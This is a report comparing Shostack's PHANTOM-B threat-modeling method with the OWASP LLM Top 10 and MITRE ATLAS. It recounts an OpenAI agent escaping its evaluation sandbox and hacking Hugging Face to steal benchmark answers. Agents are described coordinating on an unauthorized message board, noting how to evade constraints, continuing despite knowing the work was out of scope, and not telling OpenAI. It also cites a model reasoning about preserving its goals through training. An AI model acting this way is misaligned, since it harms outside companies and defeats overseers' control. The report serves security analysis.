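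CNN's account supports his diagnosis, though he overstates it when he writes of AI making "deployment or mission decisions". People made those decisions, using a document that looked like any other intelligence report. His question about what came from AI therefore seems the most useful of the three. An analyst who believed the chatbot might have promised in good faith to stand by the report, but knowing which parts came from a chatbot would have shown the commanders what to check. Officials found this out only just before the planned boarding.

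A human check can still fail if the reviewer has no good way to judge the output. On the Shostack + Associates blog, he calls a Dutch scandal a "horrific example" of over-reliance. Authorities accused 26,000 families of tax fraud based on an algorithm whose results they couldn't explain, and the government later resigned. Civil servants had reviewed every case the algorithm flagged. The algorithm was not an LLM, but a manager who reviews an LLM's expense decisions and sees only its summary could fail in the same way.

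### Missing security engineering and the Hugging Face incident

The remaining threat is missing security engineering. Shostack says adding an LLM magnifies ordinary security and privacy failures. He particularly worries about companies that rush to ship, or that use "vibe coding" (having an LLM write the software) and release programs nobody understands. The team should ask whether it has done the rest of its usual security process. In the shop, that would include checking that customers are who they claim to be and logging who looked up which order.

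The white paper gives no specific example of this, but the Hugging Face incident could serve as one. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent under evaluation on a hacking benchmark had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*). Reuters then reported that OpenAI had taken a week to notice (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*).

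Sources in the Reuters story said that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. Shostack responded in Shostack + Associates' *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident* that "Volume overwhelms everything, especially judgment". He concluded that the team either couldn't or wouldn't slow down to look at the data.

Later findings support Shostack's point about volume. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Still, nobody should have to read them all to learn that a test system is attacking another company. An automatic alert on unexpected outside connections might have been enough. If so, the week's delay was a case of missing security engineering. Shostack doesn't mention this in his July post, though in August he partly blamed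 the incident on a failed boundary.

His second point is about benchmarks. The agent was apparently trying to steal the answers to its test, and Shostack sees this as perhaps the ultimate expression of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. He suspects, based on the Reuters story and without inside knowledge, that OpenAI was watching scores instead of looking at what its models did. The incident is a slightly odd example of a meaningless score, because breaking into a company to steal the answers to a hacking test takes some hacking skill. The warning applies more directly to ordinary products. If the shop judges its chatbot by how many complaints it closes without human help, the chatbot may score well by refunding everyone.

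The third point is about notes that Reuters says an agent left, "apparently for future versions of itself", on how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints. Shostack asks why anyone would assume they were for future versions. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so it may write notes to keep track of a long task. He suggests calling these "virtual post-its" and thinks Reuters is anthropomorphizing the agent, which distracts people from analyzing what they see.

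His alternative looks too simple now. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents had coordinated the hack over several days on a shared message board that the company hadn't authorized. Some of the agents' notes may have been reminders to themselves, but much of the writing was for other agents. An analyst who assumed it was all reminders would have missed the coordination.

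Considering future versions wasn't unreasonable either. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), the AI safety organization Apollo Research reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally wrote in its reasoning, without being prompted to, about how its actions in training would affect later models. It seemed to be trying to preserve goals that it thought its developers wanted. This doesn't show what OpenAI's agent meant by its notes, but it does mean that investigators should test such an explanation against the logs before dismissing it as anthropomorphism.

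Some of the logged reasoning is hard to describe without mentioning purposes. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes an agent that recognized the attack was outside its intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anthropic's study of stated reasoning is a reason for caution, since the text may leave out what drove the agent. But investigators can still usefully ask what the agents were trying to do, because they can check the answer against the agents' later actions.

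Shostack's warning against expecting guilt or remorse is better supported. Axios reported that a few of the roughly 1,200 agents considered telling OpenAI what was going on, but none did.

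## How his approach compares with the OWASP Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS

Shostack reviewed other people's threat models of AI for years before he published PHANTOM-B. His January 2020 post for Shostack + Associates covered Microsoft's guidance on machine learning, which listed eleven attacks and six failures. One column recorded whether the attacker was misusing the system in a technical sense. Shostack called it "a poster child for why diagrams are so helpful", because without a diagram a reader can't see where the attacker is or what access the attack requires, as with Microsoft's claim that altering an X-ray takes no special privileges.

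He had other complaints. The list put model inversion (working out a model's training data from its answers) next to attacks on ordinary software dependencies, although different people in a company would probably worry about each. Three of the eight questions about harm to customers concerned trolling or bad publicity, and there was very little on bias. The emphasis on review questions suggested that a security advisor would inspect the product just before launch. Shostack rewrote some of the questions for use during design, for example "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how will you know?"

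The next month Shostack reviewed the Berryville Institute's 78 risks. Berryville tied its risks to the nine components in a diagram, but he found some entries hard to tell apart. For instance, Berryville listed "data confidentiality" and "storage" as separate risks to raw data, though bad storage is one way to lose confidentiality. The list also mixed things attackers do with things that go wrong by themselves and with consequences, such as legal trouble. He concluded that the list was an analysis rather than a tool for doing an analysis.

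The same criticism applies to PHANTOM-B, which also mixes attacks with faults and mistakes. Shostack can reply that prompts don't all have to be of one kind, as long as each one helps somebody think of a threat. That seems right, but by the same reasoning, some of the untidiness he found in Berryville's list would also be acceptable.

By about 2025, Shostack was objecting to AI risk guidance in general. He wrote on the Shostack + Associates blog that much of it is unclear about the scenario, assigns work that nobody will fund, and comes from committees that won't set priorities. He also objected that some tasks are impossible to complete. For example, a reader told to "Estimate the likelihood that an attacker will..." may know no more about it than the person who wrote the instruction. According to his company's recap of the Black Hat talk on the same blog, the existing catalogues take a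 lot of training to use, and teams working through them keep rediscovering what STRIDE already covers.

### The 2026 OWASP list

The best-known of these catalogues changed a few weeks after the PHANTOM-B white paper came out. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August, with explanations, attack scenarios and mitigations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* and a summary that SC Media produced with OWASP describe the entries, which in rank order are roughly:

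1. Prompt injection: input changes the model's behavior in ways the developer didn't intend.
2. Sensitive information disclosure: the system exposes confidential data.
3. Excessive agency: the model can do damage because it has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs.
4. Supply chain: somebody tampers with a model, dataset or other component that comes from outside.
5. Data and model poisoning: somebody corrupts what the model learns from, or the model itself.
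6. Unbounded consumption: uncontrolled use lets attackers disrupt the service, run up its costs or copy the model.
7. Misinformation: wrong but credible output influences a person, a program or an agent.
8. Hidden context exposure: an attacker gets hold of the system prompt or other text that users aren't supposed to see.
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses: flaws in the search system that finds documents for the model let attackers plant results or extract information.
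10. Improper output handling: other software uses the model's output without making it safe first.

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment. For this one, according to the security company ReversingLabs, the project also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Software classifiers sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail. According to the security vendor Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the vote still counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

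The practitioner vote and the incident data ranked prompt injection and misinformation differently. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be true, but the data would look the same if the attacks were simply rare. The better reason to keep prompt injection near the top is that researchers who adapt their attacks still get past the defenses.

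Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and finished seventh. This gap is some of the best outside support for the contents of PHANTOM-B. Shostack gave two of its eight letters to hallucination and over-reliance, which can do harm without an attacker, and OWASP's voters seem to have underrated that kind of failure. How much they underrated it is uncertain, because false answers are probably more likely to be recorded in a database of AI harms than in a vulnerability database, and the result depends on how many records came from each.

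### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS is organized around attackers. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense says MITRE created it because traditional security models don't fully capture the ways to attack AI systems. A tactic is what an attacker wants to achieve at some stage, such as getting data out, and a technique is a way to do it. Case studies show how techniques worked together in particular attacks. One from 2021 describes a backdoor in the deep learning models of mobile apps.

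The ATLAS release of 27 May 2026 has 16 tactics and 101 techniques, according to a copy of the data file from MITRE (2026). The training company EC-Council gives 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. Its technique count is probably higher because it includes sub-techniques. The catalogue is growing quickly. In September 2025, MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques and 33 case studies.

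A team designing a shop's chatbot can't go through all of this in a meeting, so Shostack's complaint about effort is fair. His complaint about academic findings is harder to apply to ATLAS, which now grades each technique by the evidence for it. A grade of "feasible", for example, means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. MITRE's Cunningham (2026) announced a filter for these grades in May, so a team short of time can leave out the "feasible" techniques.

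### Shostack's ratings

The white paper compares PHANTOM-B with its competitors, and the table below gives Shostack's ratings. SAIF is Google's Secure AI Framework, the AI Exchange is another OWASP guide, and the Berryville entry is the institute's later analysis of LLMs.

| Tool | Amount of detail | Threat uniqueness | Work to learn it | Work to apply it | Who it suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
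| PHANTOM-B | Low | High | Low | Low | People who use LLMs |
| OWASP Top 10 | High | Low | Low | Medium | Developers |
| ATLAS | High | Medium | High | High | People who use LLMs |
| Google SAIF | High | High | Medium | Low | LLM engineers |
| Berryville analysis | High | High | High | High | People who train LLMs |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Data scientists |

Shostack doesn't say how he arrived at the ratings, and his row on MAESTRO, a threat modeling framework for AI agents, is a reason to treat them with caution. He marks MAESTRO as "not evaluated" on three of the five points, yet rates the effort of learning it "very high". In a footnote, he explains that MAESTRO doesn't use his own Four Question Framework.

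However, he gives PHANTOM-B the lowest score for detail and rates SAIF at least as well on everything except the effort to learn it, so the table isn't simply an advertisement. An LLM engineer who took the ratings at face value might reasonably choose SAIF.

"Threat uniqueness" is the least clear column, since the white paper never defines it. The footnotes suggest that a tool scores lower when its threats duplicate each other or repeat an older list. ATLAS gets "medium" because most of its tactics overlap with those of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. According to the release notes in MITRE ATLAS's *October 2021* (2021), 14 of the 16 tactics at the time came from ATT&CK. But a security team that already uses ATT&CK may find the overlap convenient, because the team has less to learn.

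OWASP is rated "low", and the footnote gives as an example two entries from the 2025 edition, LLM02 (sensitive information disclosure) and LLM07 (system prompt leakage). Shostack regards both as cases of STRIDE's information disclosure. In the 2026 edition, LLM07 is misinformation, and system prompt leakage has become LLM08, hidden context exposure.

The overlap remains under the new number. LLM08 now covers everything the application gives the model that the user doesn't see, including retrieved policy text and descriptions of the tools it can call. If the shop's developers leave a database password in the system prompt and the chatbot reveals it, the failure fits both entries. Some reason remains to keep them separate. A description of the chatbot's refund tool may not be confidential, but an attacker can use it to choose a target. For LLM08, OWASP advises assuming that attackers can discover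 the hidden text, which a team thinking only about customers' data might not consider.

One overlapping pair wouldn't justify a low mark for the whole OWASP list, but Shostack could have cited more overlap. Unbounded consumption is largely denial of service, poisoning is tampering, and excessive agency is close to elevation of privilege. Misinformation is the only one of the ten with no obvious place in STRIDE. By the same standard, "high" looks generous for PHANTOM-B, since its "missing security engineering" category relies on the team going back to STRIDE and Shostack accepts that one problem may fit several of its letters.

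### Can a list of flaws be used for threat modeling?

In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack argues that a general list can't predict how a particular architecture will fail, though he accepts that such lists are excellent for awareness. This is his main argument against relying on the OWASP list, and it doesn't depend on the ratings. PHANTOM-B is meant to make a team ask what can go wrong in the system it is working on.

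Shostack is right about the limits of a list, but his eight words can't describe an architecture either. A team finds the specific threats by applying each word to each LLM in the diagram, and it could do the same with OWASP's ten entries. At the arrow from the shop's chatbot to its payment system, "excessive agency" should lead the team to consider unsupervised refunds about as well as "over-reliance" does. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that security teams already use the list as a checklist for threat modeling.

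The difference is partly in how developers work. Shostack's instructions start from the diagram, whereas a developer can read a list of ten common risks, decide that they sound familiar and never look at the diagram. The two lists also differ in content. The following matching of their items is this report's own interpretation and comes from neither Shostack nor OWASP.

| PHANTOM-B threat | Closest entries in OWASP 2026 | Fit |
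| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | LLM01 Prompt injection | Close |
| Hallucination | LLM07 Misinformation | Close |
| Anthropomorphization | None | LLM07 covers some of the results, when people believe a wrong answer |
| Non-explainability | None | No clear equivalent |
| Training issues | LLM04 Supply chain; LLM05 Data and model poisoning | Close for deliberate poisoning, weaker for accidental bad data |
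| Over-reliance | LLM03 Excessive agency; LLM07 Misinformation | Good, but split between the model's powers and people's belief in it |
| Missing security engineering | LLM02, LLM04, LLM06, LLM08, LLM09, LLM10 | Loose, because the letter names none of these risks |
| Biases | None | OWASP treats bias as a cause or result of other risks |

Non-explainability is probably the most serious gap in the OWASP Top 10. On the Shostack + Associates blog, Shostack quoted an essay in which Ignacio Cofone writes that in the Dutch tax fraud scandal, the algorithm had been approved and escalation paths and appeal rights existed on paper, but none of this enabled the institution to answer for the outcome. A team checking a similar system against the OWASP list might find security weaknesses and still not ask whether anyone could explain a decision to the family it affected.

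OWASP's document does mention bias. Prompt injection can produce biased output, for example, and biased data can cause misinformation. But a model can rank women's résumés lower without being attacked or stating anything false, so the problem could fall outside all ten entries. OWASP might reply that this is a matter for employment lawyers and that its list is about security. Shostack has taken the wider view since at least 2020, when he criticized Microsoft for the same omission.

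Anthropomorphization is a less important gap. It is one reason designers choose weak controls, such as an appeal to the chatbot's conscience, but a team can find and replace a weak control without discussing why somebody thought it would work.

PHANTOM-B's own gaps are more technical. It has no letter for unbounded consumption. Shostack would presumably leave this to STRIDE, which covers denial of service, but people associate that term with a site that crashes or slows down. An attacker can also run up the shop's bill while its chatbot keeps working, by sending questions that cost little to send but a lot to answer. Counting requests may not catch this, because a few can cost a great deal, so OWASP recommends limits on tokens and spending.

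Vector and embedding weaknesses have no letter either. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and many applications use them to find documents relevant to a question. Suppose a company runs chatbots for fifty shops and keeps all their documents in one search index. SC Media notes that attackers may be able to infer information about other customers' documents in such a system even when the login controls work. The white paper's starting question about what data the LLM can reach could lead a team to this problem, but the eight words alone probably wouldn't unless someone on the team already knew how the search worked.

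### What the catalogues add

PHANTOM-B deliberately offers no advice on what to do about a threat once a team has found it. For excessive agency, OWASP recommends giving the model fewer tools, and giving those tools fewer functions and permissions. The shop could do this the same afternoon by removing the chatbot's ability to issue refunds. OWASP's general advice is "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when somebody fools the model. This is close to what Shostack says about boundaries.

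The catalogues also give people in different organizations the same name for a problem. A tester can report a finding as LLM03:2026, and the shop's developers can look up what it means and how to fix it. The year in the identifier matters, as Shostack's footnote shows. OWASP (2026) announced in September that the new edition expands its mappings to other frameworks, including ATLAS. Invicti counts nine mappings, all in one appendix, which should help a company that has to show an auditor how its controls fit together.

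Developers can use the question "How could someone prompt inject?" to start a discussion, but a tester hired to break into the chatbot also needs to know which methods have worked and in what order. ATLAS's techniques and case studies are meant for that kind of work.

This detail adds to the amount of reading, which is Shostack's complaint. OWASP has had a separate Top 10 for agents since December 2025, and its LLM list is meant for models that are components of an application. A chatbot that looks up orders, remembers customers and issues refunds arguably needs both, so its developers would have twenty entries to read before opening ATLAS. They could reasonably use PHANTOM-B in the design meeting to identify threats, then consult the catalogues for details. This is consistent with Shostack's statement that PHANTOM-B isn't meant to be the authoritative source on any threat.

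### Does PHANTOM-B work?

No independent review or trial of PHANTOM-B appears to have come out by early December 2026. Shostack hasn't published how many teams took part in his validation with cloud companies and banks, what they found, or what he changed in response. He also gives no timings to support the figure of under an hour. The white paper thanks several people for feedback, including Loren Kohnfelder, one of the inventors of STRIDE. Expert feedback on a draft is useful, but it doesn't show how well a team of ordinary developers can use the method.

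Shostack's uses of PHANTOM-B on news stories are weaker evidence still. When he asked whether it could have stopped the operation against the Chinese ship, he already knew that an analyst had trusted a chatbot. "Over-reliance" describes that failure well, but it is much harder to know whether the people who gave the analyst the chatbot would have predicted the failure from a list of eight words and then paid for a checkpoint.

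The catalogues have a similar gap, because neither OWASP's incidents nor ATLAS's case studies show that a team with the catalogue finds more threats than a team without it. The incidents are evidence about which risks occur, and the case studies are evidence that attacks work. OWASP's announcement reports more than 10,000 downloads of the new edition in 48 hours, but that is evidence of demand, not of whether the catalogue helps teams find threats.

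In his review of Berryville's list, Shostack wrote that its usability could be "tested and measured" by seeing how well it worked for its intended readers. A researcher could test PHANTOM-B the same way by giving several groups of developers the same diagram of an LLM application, with either the wallet card, the OWASP list or only the four questions. Reviewers who didn't know which group had used what could then count the real threats and false alarms each group reported in an hour. Some months later, the researcher could check how many of the threats anybody had fixed.
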